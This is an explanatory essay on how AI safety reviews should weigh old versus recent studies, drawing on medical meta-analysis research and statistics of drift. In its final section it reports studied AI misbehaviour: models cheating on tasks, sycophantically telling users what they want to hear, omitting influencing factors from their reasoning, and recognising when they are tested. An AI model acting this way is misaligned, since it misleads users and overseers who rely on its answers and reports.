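When a model suggests references from memory, it does not seem to favour recent papers. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers from 1999 to 2021. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, without a search tool. At first sight, the roughly 274,000 suggestions looked newer than the papers' own references.

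But GPT-4o had made up many of the references. Algaba and colleagues could match only 43% to a real publication, though their strict matching probably missed some. The unmatched references caused the shift towards recent years; the matched ones had the same median publication year as the references the human authors had chosen. A reviewer who deleted the made-up references would therefore also remove most of the apparent preference for new work.

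GPT-4o strongly favoured highly cited papers. More than 60% of the real papers it suggested were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, over twice the share in the human lists.

Liu and colleagues found that models cited older work than people did. They removed the sentences containing citations from the 1,746 conference papers in their sample and had six models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, write replacements with the same number of references. The difference was largest for what they call contrasting citations, in which authors disagree with earlier work or present their own as an improvement on it. Human authors cited their newest sources in these contrasts, averaging 2.25 years old. The models' sources were 1.6 to 3.3 years older, and GPT-5.1's were 2.86 years older.

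The models' unfamiliarity with the latest papers can't fully explain the pattern. All 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, but the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at cited works old enough for each model to know. The comparison leaves out suggestions that the team could not match to a real publication, which made up between 18% and 60% of the total depending on the model. If these had recent dates, as GPT-4o's invented references did, the full lists would look newer than the matched suggestions alone.

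Old contrasting citations could be a serious problem for a review of AI safety, because a reviewer needs recent papers that dispute earlier findings to avoid presenting outdated results as current. The models also wrote fewer critical sentences than the human authors did, with contrasting citations making up between 11% and 17% of the models' total, compared with 19% of the human total. GPT-5.1 remained about as uncritical when Liu and colleagues gave it live web search.

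A research agent, which searches for papers, reads them and drafts a review, may look for famous older papers from its training data and then rank the newest search results first. The net effect on its reference list could favour older or newer papers, and may differ between agents. Reviewers can check part of this by having the agent screen the same papers twice, once with the publication dates hidden, and comparing which papers it keeps.

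## How can favouring recent studies distort a conclusion?

A reviewer who relies on the newest studies has less data, so the estimate may be less precise and could be too high or too low. If the newest studies are an unrepresentative sample of the tests that researchers ran, the estimate may also be biased, meaning that it tends to be wrong in the same direction each time. Adding old studies improves precision only if what they measured hasn't changed much since.

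### How much weight old data deserve

Suppose a reviewer wants to know how often current models fail a safety test, and has one new result and some older ones. If the true rate is as likely to have risen as to have fallen, the most accurate estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × old rate + (1 − w) × new rate

w = Vnew / (Vnew + Vold + D)

Vnew and Vold are the sampling variances of the two results (their squared standard errors). D is the variance of drift, or the expected squared change in the true rate between the old tests and now. The formula rearranges one that Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Power priors for replication studies*, trace to Chen and Ibrahim. D appears alongside Vold because an old result can differ from the present rate through both sampling error and change since the old tests. More old runs reduce only the sampling error.

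In an invented example, a new study runs a model 100 times and finds a failure rate of 20%. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so Vnew is 16. The older studies total 500 runs, and Vold is 3.2. The table shows the typical error of the final estimate, in percentage points, for a small and a large drift.

| Typical drift | Weight for old data | New study alone | Best weighting | Pooling that ignores drift |
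|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.69 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 16.7 |

With a drift of 2 points, D is 4 and the old studies should get more than two-thirds of the weight. Using them cuts the error from 4 points to 2.2, which would otherwise take another 222 runs on the current model. With a drift of 20 points, D is 400 and all 500 old runs add only as much information as about four new ones. Leaving them out then barely increases the error, while pooling them as if nothing had changed raises it to nearly 17 points.

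In the first row, even careless pooling beats throwing the old studies away. This is true whenever D is smaller than Vnew + Vold, which in the example means a drift of less than about 4.4 points. The threshold falls as new data accumulate, and would be about 2.2 points with 1,000 new runs instead of 100.

The formula treats D as real change in the models. An old and a new rate may also differ because the scoring changed, or because newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. A reviewer who attributes these differences to drift will discount the old result when the new one may be inaccurate.

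### Power priors

Statisticians who design clinical trials face a similar choice when they have data from an earlier trial of the same drug. Many of them use Bayesian methods, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity, and updates it with new data. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior in 2000 as a way to build that distribution from old data without trusting them fully:

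prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior

The likelihood is the probability of the old data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. The exponent a ranges from 0, which discards the old data, to 1, which counts every old observation as if it were new. In between, 500 old runs count as roughly 500 × a runs.

Pawel and colleagues show that, for results with normally distributed errors, this method and the weighted average agree exactly when

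a = Vold / (Vold + D)

In the example, a is 0.44 for the small drift, so the 500 runs count as 222 runs. For the large drift, a is 0.008, so they count as four.

In *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, Reznik (2026) derived the best exponent for discounting old data in a wide class of statistical models. His result limits how much old data can be worth. With a drift of 2 points, even a million old runs are worth at most about 400 new ones. A huge old study is therefore less informative than its size suggests, but a modest one may lose little of its value.

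He also compared discounting all the old data with keeping a smaller sample of it at full weight. For the same total weight, discounting predicts better. That seems to count against date restrictions, which keep only the recent studies at full weight. But his proof assumes that all the old data came from a single unchanging source. In a series of AI models, the oldest results often differ most from current ones, and a cut-off date may be a crude way to give them less weight. *From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of methods for borrowing from old data, describes power priors with a separate exponent for each data set, which would suit such a series better.

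All this requires some idea of how large the drift is, which reviewers of AI evidence rarely have. Checking whether the old and new results agree is often not enough to estimate it, and Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show why in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. They took two trials that compared the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection and found almost identical effects, with risk ratios of 1.17 and 1.16. They gave every value of a from 0 to 1 the same probability at the start, and after the analysis the probabilities had hardly moved. Larger trials would not have helped, because the size of drift depends on how results vary between data sets, and two data sets provide only one comparison, however many patients are in each.

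Disagreement between studies is easier to detect than agreement. In a psychology experiment that Pawel and colleagues reanalysed, the original effect was 0.21 and one replication found 0.44. The most probable value of a, the weight given to the original study, was then only about 0.05.

If a reviewer has one test result for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5, and the rates match, the behaviour might be stable or it might just happen to be similar in those two models. To tell which, the reviewer needs results from the same test on several generations. A reviewer who discards old studies loses the data that would show how much to discount them.

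A rough figure is enough. Reznik calculates that doubling the best exponent does little harm, and the same is true in the invented example. If the reviewer assumes a drift variance of 8 when the truth is 4, the error rises only from 2.23 to 2.28 points. Assuming a drift of 2 points when the truth is 20 would be serious, since it would push the error to about 14 points.

### Steady trends

Old data can keep most of its value when change follows a steady trend, because the reviewer can correct for the trend. If a failure rate has fallen by 5 points with each generation of models, the reviewer can subtract 10 points from a result two generations old to get a usable estimate of the present rate. D then covers only the unpredictable movement around the trend and the uncertainty in its slope.

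The reviewer must know the slope, though, and recent studies alone give a poor estimate of it. Suppose the rate falls by 5 points per generation, and researchers measure it in each generation with a standard error of 4 points. If the reviewer uses only the latest two generations, the estimated slope has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is larger than the decline. With five generations, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the decline is clear. The decline could still stop with the next model if the developer changes its training methods, so the corrected figure is only a forecast.

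### Temporal validity

The political scientist Kevin Munger has argued that researchers can't always make old results fit the present, however many they have. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) defines temporal validity as a kind of external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. For temporal validity, the new setting lies in the future. Munger was thinking mainly of research on online behaviour. His later *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives the example of a 2020 experiment that replaced some users' algorithmic social media feeds with chronological ones. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so Munger considered the study already historical when its results came out in 2023.

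Munger's argument depends on what statisticians call the support condition. Researchers can apply a result from one setting to another by adjusting for the conditions that affect it, but only if their data include cases with the conditions found in the new setting. In Munger's example, no number of studies from before smartphones could show how government censorship works once most protesters carry a camera and have internet access. The same problem arises when a reviewer has a hundred studies of chatbots that could only produce text and wants to know about agents that can send emails and spend money. Giving the old results less weight would not supply the missing information about agents.

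*Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) notes that projecting an effect into the future requires assumptions about conditions that nobody has observed. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* derives limits on how fast the uncertainty in an old estimate grows. In its worked example, real variation over time was mostly larger than the reported statistical uncertainty. The margin of error in an old paper covers only the statistical uncertainty in the original estimate, so readers who treat it as the uncertainty about the current value leave out what may be the larger part.

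In a later version of the argument, Munger (2023) says that applying a result to a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, which nobody can have because it lies in the future. He also holds that the rate at which knowledge decays is unpredictable. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply that many changes have causes which researchers can study. One of their examples is MMLU, a widely publicised multiple-choice test for language models. Companies have a strong incentive to adapt their models to such a test, so an upward drift in scores is unsurprising.

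The reply is more useful to a reviewer than the original argument, because a reviewer who knows why a result might change can make a reasonable guess at how much it has changed. Scores that developers compete over probably change quickly, while a behaviour that no developer has tried to alter may change more slowly, though a change in training could shift it by accident.

Two papers published on the same day can also differ greatly in how well they describe the present, because some studies take much longer than others. In a 2026 passage quoted by Rubin, who writes a newsletter on research methods, Munger compares how long an experiment takes with how long its subject stays the same. A team can run a benchmark in days, while a randomised trial with patients may take more than a year.

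A reviewer has to know which conditions affect a result, and whether they still hold, to judge its temporal validity. AI papers often omit even basic conditions, such as whether a model's reasoning mode was on.

### Time-lag bias

Knowing the drift exactly would not help a reviewer whose new results were unrepresentative. Medical researchers have studied one cause of this, time-lag bias, since the 1990s. Ioannidis (1998) followed 109 HIV treatment trials that two research groups ran between 1986 and 1996. The median time from the first patient to publication was 4.3 years for trials that favoured the new treatment and 6.5 years for negative trials.

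Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?*, a 2024 review of 204 reports that tracked 165,135 trials, found a smaller gap. Trials with positive results took an average of 2 years to publish, compared with 2.6 years for those with negative results or null ones, which show no clear effect. Only 53% of the trials reached full publication, and the odds of publication were 2.69 times as high for those with positive results. The review advises reviewers to watch for time-lag bias, especially when updating a review, because null results are most likely to be missing from the newest batch of trials.

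Not every study has found a delay. Jefferson, Fairhurst and colleagues (2016), in *No difference found in time to publication by statistical significance*, looked at trials published in four leading medical journals over a year and found no difference. This is limited reassurance, because null results most commonly appear somewhere obscure or not at all, and the study would have missed those. Jefferson and colleagues also mention a trial of deworming and vitamin A in a million children in India, whose researchers held back the findings for eight years because they worried that the results did not support existing evidence and policy.

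A seven-month gap between the publication of positive and null results makes little difference to a review that covers twenty years of trials, but it would remove nearly all the null results from a review of AI papers from the past six months. The gap may well be shorter for AI papers, since researchers can post a preprint without waiting for a journal. However, preprints remove only part of the delay. In the HIV trials, researchers took a median of 1.0 years to submit a positive result and 1.6 years to submit a negative one, while the time from submission to publication differed by only 0.3 years.

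Some of the lag in publishing null results has a legitimate cause. A team looking for a way to make a model misbehave can stop and write up its work as soon as it finds one, while a team that has found nothing has good reason to keep trying. Ioannidis found a similar pattern in the HIV trials, where those that stopped early had significant results and those that ran longer often did not.

Suppose ten teams test a new model for the same failure. Four find it and post their papers within two months of the model's release. The other six don't find it, and only three of them publish, ten months after the release. A reviewer who searches three months after the release sees four studies, all reporting the failure. After a year, the count is four out of seven. The true figure is four out of ten, but waiting longer won't correct the count because the last three results are never published.

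Now suppose a successor comes out after a year and ten teams test it, with the same results. Three months later, a reviewer finds the failure in 4 of 4 studies of the new model and 4 of 7 studies of the old one. The new model looks worse, although both models had the same test results. If this happens with every release, each model will seem alarming when it is new and less so later, and a reviewer who always prefers the latest model will never see the later studies that correct the first impression.

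A strict date window can even reverse the conclusion. Twelve months after the first model's release, a search limited to the previous three months would find only the three late studies, and the failure appeared in none of them.

Favouring recent studies biases a review towards the results that researchers find publishable. A developer that publishes its own tests on launch day might prefer good news, while outside teams may be quicker to announce a failure than a success. A review could then be too optimistic in the first week after launch and too pessimistic in the third month.

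### Extreme first results

Early results can also be more extreme than later ones, even when all of them get published. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005), in *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, called one version of this the Proteus phenomenon, in which a dramatic first claim is followed by a dramatic refutation, and moderate results come later. They suspected that this happens because researchers and editors like controversy, and they expected to see it only where researchers can produce data quickly.

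To test the idea, they took 44 meta-analyses (statistical summaries that combine several studies) of links between genes and diseases, and 37 of clinical trials. They added the studies in order of publication and noted when the most extreme results appeared. In the genetic research, studies disagreed most near the beginning. The first point where the studies could be compared produced the most favourable result in 22 cases and the least favourable in 10. The next point produced the most favourable result in 5 cases and the least favourable in 15. The clinical trials showed no such sequence.

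Testing a language model can be quick, which makes it more like genetic research than a clinical trial. Anyone with access can run a few hundred prompts in an afternoon, and a rival team can respond within weeks. This speed makes the Proteus phenomenon plausible in AI research, but the argument rests on analogy.

A simpler pattern, in which early studies exaggerate an effect and later ones find a smaller one, does occur in trials. MinnPost's *Mayo Clinic* (2018) describes a Mayo Clinic study of trials of drugs and devices for chronic conditions, which found that more than a third of the early trials gave substantially inflated results compared with later ones. Ioannidis (2008) lists evaluations from many fields in which early studies overestimated effects on average, though he notes that some factors occasionally lead to underestimates.

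Small samples and a preference for publishing large effects are enough to produce the exaggeration. Suppose a model fails a test 10% of the time, many teams each run it 20 times, and a team writes a paper only if it sees a failure rate of at least 20%. About 13% of the teams will reach that threshold by chance. Their papers will report an average failure rate of 22%, more than twice the true rate, even if none of them contains a mistake. If each team ran the model 200 times, almost none would reach the threshold.

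The most complete check on the size of the problem is *A large-scale assessment of temporal trends in meta-analyses* (Fanshawe, Shaw and Spence, 2017). They took the largest meta-analysis from each Cochrane review of a treatment published between 2008 and 2012, and studied the 1,288 that included at least four studies. In 57% of these, the first study's effect was in the same direction as the combined estimate but more extreme. Chance alone would produce about 50%, so the typical distortion is slight. But in 13% the first study differed significantly from the later ones, and by one method 56% of the meta-analyses had some trend over time. Fanshawe and colleagues found no area of medicine in which trends were consistently more common, and concluded that the causes probably depend on the context. A reviewer therefore can't correct for inflated first results by a standard amount.

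These findings concern the first studies of a question, so they are not a case against new studies in general. When researchers have studied a question for years, the newest paper is among the last in the series, and the same evidence suggests that it will often be closer to the truth than the first paper. New results deserve extra suspicion when they are also first results, which is often the case in AI research because each major release starts a new series of tests.

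### Shared models and laboratories

Ten recent papers may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Researchers working at the same time tend to test the same few popular models. They may also share question sets, code and even the language model that marks the answers, so one flaw can affect all their results. A narrow date range can therefore leave a reviewer with many studies of the same model, which may not even be a current one. GPT-4o, for example, was still popular in early 2026.

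Twelve studies of a single model are excellent evidence about that model, but for a claim about language models in general, the number of models matters more than the number of studies. Suppose that failure rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and that each study has a standard error of 4 points. Twelve studies spread evenly over three models estimate the average rate across models with a standard error of 5.9 points, while five studies of five different models estimate it with a standard error of 4.8. A reviewer who treated the twelve studies as independent would report a standard error of 3.1 points, which is far too small.

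Social scientists have had the same problem with much larger samples. Munger describes work by the economist Hunt Allcott on a programme that researchers had tested on 508,000 households in ten places. Researchers learned a great deal about those places from the tests, but rather little about others. When Allcott used the results to predict the programme's effect elsewhere, the errors were about ten times the reported standard error.

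Older studies can add variety to the evidence because they tested different models, often with different methods. If a failure appears in models from three developers over three years, it is unlikely to be caused by a quirk of one system or one test.

### No time for replication

Nobody has had time to replicate a result published last month or to try the experiment with different prompts, and critics may not have looked at the code. Ioannidis (2005) found that later studies quite often contradicted highly cited clinical research or found weaker effects. Among the highly cited randomised trials, those that were contradicted or had their effects revised downwards were smaller than those that were replicated or went unchallenged.

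An old result that nobody has refuted isn't necessarily more reliable than a new one, because perhaps nobody has tried to replicate it. Suppose that 30% of surprising new findings are wrong, and that a replication attempt exposes 80% of the wrong ones but mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. If every finding gets one attempt, only about 9% of the unrefuted findings are wrong. If only one finding in ten gets an attempt, 28% of the unrefuted findings are wrong, which is close to the original 30%.

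AI research may be closer to the second situation, because authors rarely retest their own results and developers retire the models. A 2024 paper that two other teams have reproduced therefore deserves more trust, as an account of the models tested, than a single paper from last month. Age alone does not make a 2024 paper more reliable if nobody has retested its results.

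## What happens in medicine when reviews leave out older studies?

Medical researchers have rules about date restrictions and have also tested how they affect results. They removed the older studies from finished reviews and recalculated the results. Keeping the last 20 years of studies usually made little difference. Keeping only the last five years changed most results by at least a few per cent, and often left no studies.

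### When reviewers may restrict by date

Cochrane tells reviewers not to restrict a search by date unless relevant studies could only have appeared during a particular period. But reviewers who update an earlier review may search only the records added to the database since the last search, because they have already screened the rest. They go by the date a record was added rather than the date of publication, since a database may add an old paper late.

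*PRISMA-S*, a guideline for reporting literature searches, requires reviewers to state and justify any date limit. One of its examples of a justified limit is a review that covered only 2000 to 2018 because patients in newer studies better reflected the effects of the obesity epidemic. This limit would fail Cochrane's test, since researchers could have run relevant studies before 2000. The reviewers' argument that patients had changed is much like the argument that an old AI study is less relevant because the models have changed.

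The guideline still advises against using a database's built-in limits in systematic reviews because they are unreliable. Aali and Shokraneh give examples in *No Limitations to Language, Date, Publication Type, and Publication Status*. A journal may put a paper online in 2018 and assign it to an issue in 2021, and some databases never update the date. A trial that ran from 2003 to 2007 can be missing from the results of a search for studies after 2005 if the database stored its start date. They recommend removing studies by date only during screening, when a person checks each record. AI papers have the same problem with dates, since one paper may have a first preprint, a revised preprint and a conference version, all with different dates.

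Cochrane's rule would allow date limits in a lot of AI research, because the tested model often did not exist a year or two earlier, but this depends on how the reviewer words the question. A limit at GPT-5's release date would be harmless in a review of whether GPT-5 follows malicious instructions hidden in web pages, but would remove useful studies from a review of whether language models in general do so. A reviewer who always frames the question around the newest model can justify a new cut-off at every release, and will then start each review with almost no evidence.

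Many medical reviewers restrict studies by date without giving a reason. Helbach, Pieper and colleagues (2022), in *Restrictions and their reporting in systematic reviews of effectiveness*, examined a random sample of 535 reviews from 2000 to 2019. They found that 149 restricted the publication period, and only 33 of those gave a reason. The most common reason, given in nine reviews, was a wish to include only recent evidence, which restates the restriction without justifying it. Cochrane reviewers restricted the period in 9.9% of their reviews, while other reviewers did so in 31.1%.

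Date limits are much more common in rapid reviews. *Rapid evidence synthesis approach for limits on the search date* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that put the share of rapid reviews with date limits at 68% to 89%.

### Recalculating with only the recent studies

Xu and colleagues tested how narrow such a window could be before results changed. They collected Cochrane reviews from January 2003 to May 2018 and extracted the meta-analyses that had at least five studies. Of these, 21,363 had yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, and 7,683 had outcomes on a scale, such as blood pressure. They recalculated each combined result using only studies from the last 40 years, then 35 and so on down to three, counting back from the newest study. They also repeated the literature searches for 219 of the reviews to see how much screening each limit would save.

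The table shows the changes for yes-or-no outcomes, measured as odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without the treatment, and a value of 1 means no difference. The figures for studies lost and screening saved are medians.

| Studies kept | Studies lost | Result changed by 5% or more | Direction reversed | Screening saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 40 years | 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
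| Last 20 years | 0% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Last 15 years | 0% | 21.6% | 3.5% | 33.6% |
| Last 10 years | 20.0% | 38.6% | 7.2% | 45.1% |
| Last 7 years | 40.0% | 53.2% | 11.0% | 58.4% |
| Last 5 years | 52.4% | 63.7% | 14.0% | 66.7% |
| Last 3 years | 66.7% | 74.5% | 18.1% | 77.8% |

The wide windows changed few results mainly because they removed few studies. The typical meta-analysis lost no studies until the window shrank to ten years. How much the results changed also depended on the measure. When Xu and colleagues expressed the same outcomes as differences in risk, the ten-year window changed 55% of results by 5% or more, presumably because even a tiny change is a large percentage of a small difference.

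To balance accuracy against effort, they used a formula called the Youden index:

index = share of results that stayed within 5% + share of screening saved − 1

An index of 0 means that the share of results a reviewer gets wrong equals the share of work saved. The figures in the table give an index of 0.03 for a five-year window, 0.06 for ten years, 0.12 for 15 and 0.11 for 20. Even for the best windows, the share of work saved is only a little larger than the share of results the reviewer gets wrong. The formula gives equal weight to a percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of screening, which few people who rely on a safety review would accept.

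Xu and colleagues concluded that limiting a rapid review to studies from the last 10 to 20 years is generally reasonable, and that 20 years is best if users will tolerate an error of only 5% or 10%. They said this advice doesn't apply to technologies with a clear date of invention or market entry, because that date is the natural cut-off. They also warned that accuracy is lower when the outcome is a harm caused by the treatment. Harms are often rare, so estimating them takes a lot of data, and the same is true of many serious failures in AI models.

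### Windows with no studies in them

An earlier experiment produced larger losses. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, recalculated the main result of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, which included 16,088 studies in total but typically only four per meta-analysis. They counted each time window back from the date of the review's search, so a window could exclude every study, whereas Xu and colleagues always kept the newest one.

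With a five-year window, 48.2% of the meta-analyses lost all their studies, and 19.1% kept a result within 5% of the original. With a 20-year window, 10.5% lost all their studies and 70.8% stayed within 5%. But among the meta-analyses that still had usable data after the five-year cut, about 38% stayed within 5% of the original, close to the 36% that Xu and colleagues found. Most of the difference between the two experiments at five years is therefore due to meta-analyses that had no studies left.

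Marshall and colleagues point out that a reviewer who finds no studies is unlikely to draw a false conclusion and can search further back. But a reviewer who finds two recent studies has no similar reason to suspect that the search missed four older ones.

The limits almost never reversed a statistically significant effect. With the five-year window, this happened in only 2 of the 2,512 meta-analyses. The table above gives 14% for this window because Xu and colleagues counted every result that crossed the line of no difference, including tiny and uncertain ones. More often, the limits made results less certain. A significant effect stopped being significant in 201 meta-analyses, while a non-significant effect became significant in 29. A hurried reader may take "no significant effect" to mean "no effect", and in a safety review this could make a well-established failure look doubtful.

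The date limits also didn't favour one side much. In comparisons with a placebo, usual care or no treatment, the five-year limit shifted results against the treatment by an average of 3.5% among the odds ratios that changed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% in its favour to 7.8% against. Only the 15-year limit produced a statistically significant shift, of 4.5%. Leaving out old studies therefore mostly made the results of these reviews less precise. This doesn't rule out time-lag bias in AI reviews with much shorter windows, because five years is long compared with the usual delay in publishing null results.

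Leaving out old trials may have improved some results. Of the trials that the five-year window removed, 57% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they randomized patients, compared with 32% of the trials that remained. Both experiments treated the full meta-analysis as the correct answer, so removing a flawed trial counted as an error if it changed the result. But date is a crude test of quality, because the other 43% of the removed trials had no such problem and a reviewer who checked quality directly could have kept them.

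Reviewers who need to save time may do better by searching only PubMed, instead of several databases, than by leaving out older studies. Searching only PubMed left 81% of results within 5% of the original, more than any date limit did. This figure assumes that the reviewer's search finds every relevant study in PubMed, which may be optimistic.

### How recent should the last search be?

A review can also mislead by missing new studies. Marshall and colleagues, citing a 2007 report by Shojania and others, say that systematic reviews quickly become outdated after publication. They also put the average time from registering a review's plan to publishing the review at 67 weeks, so a team that searches only at the start may miss more than a year of research. Cochrane limits the age of the last search to 12 months to guard against this, though both Cochrane and *PRISMA-S* prefer six months.

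These rules require reviewers to add new studies but don't give them permission to drop old ones. A review that covers trials from 1960 to last month is as up to date as one that covers only the past year.

Some journal editors and peer reviewers reject reviews whose last search is more than a year old. Stokes, Sutcliffe and Thomas (2023), in *Is a one-size-fits-all '12-month rule' appropriate*, argue against a fixed limit because reviews age at different rates. A review of treatments for a new disease may be out of date well within 12 months, and a single new trial can overturn its conclusion. Reviews of patients' views on their care stay current for longer, because cultural norms change slowly. Stokes and colleagues also worry that the limit pushes teams towards narrow questions that they can answer quickly. Peer review of a complex review has sometimes taken six months at their own research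 centre. They suggest that journals let authors explain why an older search is still good enough.

They argue their case without measuring it, and they produce the kind of long review that the rule penalises. Still, the distinction is useful for AI. A year-old search is probably far too old for a review of how well models write software, but it may be recent enough for a review of why people trust confident wrong answers, if people still use the products in much the same way.

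### The death of Ellen Roche

Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death* gives a well-known example of what can happen when researchers miss old evidence. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University's asthma centre, volunteered for an experiment on the reflex that protects healthy lungs from asthma attacks. She inhaled hexamethonium, a blood pressure drug from the 1950s and 1960s. She developed a cough, her lungs and kidneys began to fail, and she died on 2 June, about a month after joining the study.

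*Death of a normal volunteer highlights problems with research review*, an account in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, describes how the lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had checked the safety of hexamethonium by searching PubMed and consulting current textbooks. He found four studies of the inhaled drug, with 20 patients in total. He did not look up the journals of the 1950s, in which doctors had reported lung damage. PubMed went back only to 1966, according to a 2001 article quoted in Testing Treatments.

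Textbooks may have added to the problem. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* notes that older textbooks warned of serious lung complications, while the current one that Togias used did not. Doctors had stopped prescribing the drug by then, so writers of newer textbooks had little reason to mention its dangers.

The date cut-off was only part of what went wrong before Roche's death. Nobody chose 1966 as a limit, and a better search of the same database might have found the evidence of lung damage. The US Office for Human Research Protections (2001), which investigated the death, told Johns Hopkins that this evidence was "readily available via routine MEDLINE and Internet database searches". (MEDLINE is the main collection of records in PubMed.) The evidence was also in recent lung pathology textbooks. Quint (2001), in *The Blame Game*, reported that medical librarians who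 searched the same files quickly found relevant papers, although they knew what to look for. Reaching the mid-1960s in PubMed took two searches, and finding the earliest papers required the index term "Methonium Compounds", which Quint doubted that Togias knew.

The old evidence was also indirect. Doctors in the 1950s had injected patients with hexamethonium for months to treat high blood pressure, whereas Roche inhaled it. The early reports could not show what inhaling the drug would do, but they were a good reason to investigate further before giving it to volunteers. A study of an old AI model often has the same limited value for understanding a new one.

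Meanwhile, the newer evidence made the drug look safer than it was. California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes* describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, that Togias had cited as his main evidence that people could safely inhale large doses. Three of the researchers inhaled the drug without harm, and then six volunteers took it. One volunteer withdrew with a headache. Another went to an emergency room with chest tightness and shortness of breath, and doctors eventually decided that the cause was probably viral pneumonia. The researchers did not think the drug had caused either illness, so they left both out of their paper. Togias's lawyer said that if they had reported a serious lung reaction, the later experiments probably would not have happened.

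Even if none of the 20 patients in the four studies had fallen ill, the studies would have been weak evidence of safety. If a drug seriously harms 14% of the people who inhale it, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 20 people will be seriously harmed (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The Office for Human Research Protections also found failures unrelated to old papers. The first volunteer to inhale the drug, hexamethonium, had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers could have stopped then without having read any research from the 1950s, but they did not report the illness promptly and gave the drug to other people before the symptoms had gone. They had bought the hexamethonium from a chemical supplier, and its label restricted it to laboratory use. The ethics board approved the study without discussing it at a full meeting.

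The case is still a fair warning against relying on a few small, recent, seemingly reassuring studies when older reports describe harm. But people remember it because somebody died, and it can't show how often an old study would change a conclusion. The recalculated meta-analyses are much better evidence on that question.

### What applies to AI

The number of years does not apply to AI. Human bodies have changed little in 40 years, so a drug that damaged lungs in 1955 was likely to damage them in 2001. Medical evidence does become outdated, as the obesity example shows, but usually slowly enough that old trials deserve nearly full weight. AI models can change within months, and a prompt that made a 2023 model misbehave may have no effect on a 2026 model because the developer has trained the behaviour away.

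This difference also makes the experiments hard to copy for AI. Xu and Marshall could use the full meta-analysis as their standard because a treatment's effect should be much the same in old and new trials. If removing old studies from a review of AI models changed the result, the new result might be more accurate. Researchers would have to compare both results with a fresh test of current models to find out.

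Narrow date windows changed the results of medical reviews because they removed so many studies. The same problem applies to AI reviews, where a one-year window could easily remove as large a share of studies as a five-year window does in medicine. Rare failures are especially likely to go unnoticed in a small set of recent tests, just as the danger of hexamethonium went unnoticed.

An old AI result is a weaker guide to the present than an old medical one, but it is much easier to check. Togias could not have found out whether hexamethonium was dangerous to inhale without putting someone at risk. A researcher who reads that a 2023 model revealed private data in response to a certain prompt can try the same prompt on a current model, with invented data, in an afternoon.

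## Which AI safety findings have held across model generations?

Several of the best-known AI safety problems first measured in older models persist in newer ones. Current models still cheat on tasks, side with users too readily, and omit from their written reasoning factors that influenced their answers. The rates of these behaviors vary so much between models and between tests that old figures are a poor guide to current rates. Other findings no longer hold, including some early reassuring ones about biological threats.

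### When is a finding durable?

To test whether a finding is durable, a reviewer puts the same question to several generations of models and compares a measured quantity with a reference value. Take sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. If researchers measure the share of a model's arguments that support the user's view, the natural reference value is 50%. The finding is durable if

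measured value − reference value

has the same sign in every generation tested, and the difference is too large to be sampling error.

One successful retest isn't much evidence that a finding holds across model generations. If the direction of a result were a coin toss in each generation, one retest would agree with the original half the time, and four retests would all agree only 1 time in 16. Retests on successive models from one developer are weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because those models share much of their training. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, warns that a finding in GPT-4 may not carry over to Llama or Claude, so it helps to test models from several developers.

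A badly chosen reference value makes it too easy for a finding to count as having held. If the reference value is a cheating rate of zero, the claim that models sometimes cheat holds for as long as any model cheats even once. A reader who wants to know whether cheating is still a problem needs a higher reference value, such as the rate that would be unacceptable in a particular use.

Reusing the same prompts across model generations also takes some care, because prompts become outdated. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade (2026) gave 14 models a set of harmful requests from 2024 and a modernised set, and used the same language model to judge the responses to both. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal), the models scored an average of 0.06 lower on the new requests, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower. Rerunning only the old set would have made that model look safer than it was. GPT-5.5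 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters in their developers' services blocked every request before it reached the model. Comparing those scores with an earlier model's would therefore not show whether the newer model itself was safer.

Some retests reuse a model or data from earlier work so that their results can be compared with the old ones. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a study of how language models write, compared texts from 2024 models with texts from newer ones. The researchers first reran one of the old models, Mistral 7B, to check that their own set-up produced comparable text. They could do this because the model is open-weight. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) revisited a 2023 study of a single OpenAI model. That model is no longer available, but the researchers could compare 41 open-weight models with the same human participants because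 the original team had published the participants' data.

### Mechanisms, tendencies, rates and inabilities

One paper can contain several kinds of finding, which age differently. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five assistants tended to shift their answers towards what the user seemed to believe. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, but that rate is specific to one model, one set of questions and one way of challenging the answer.

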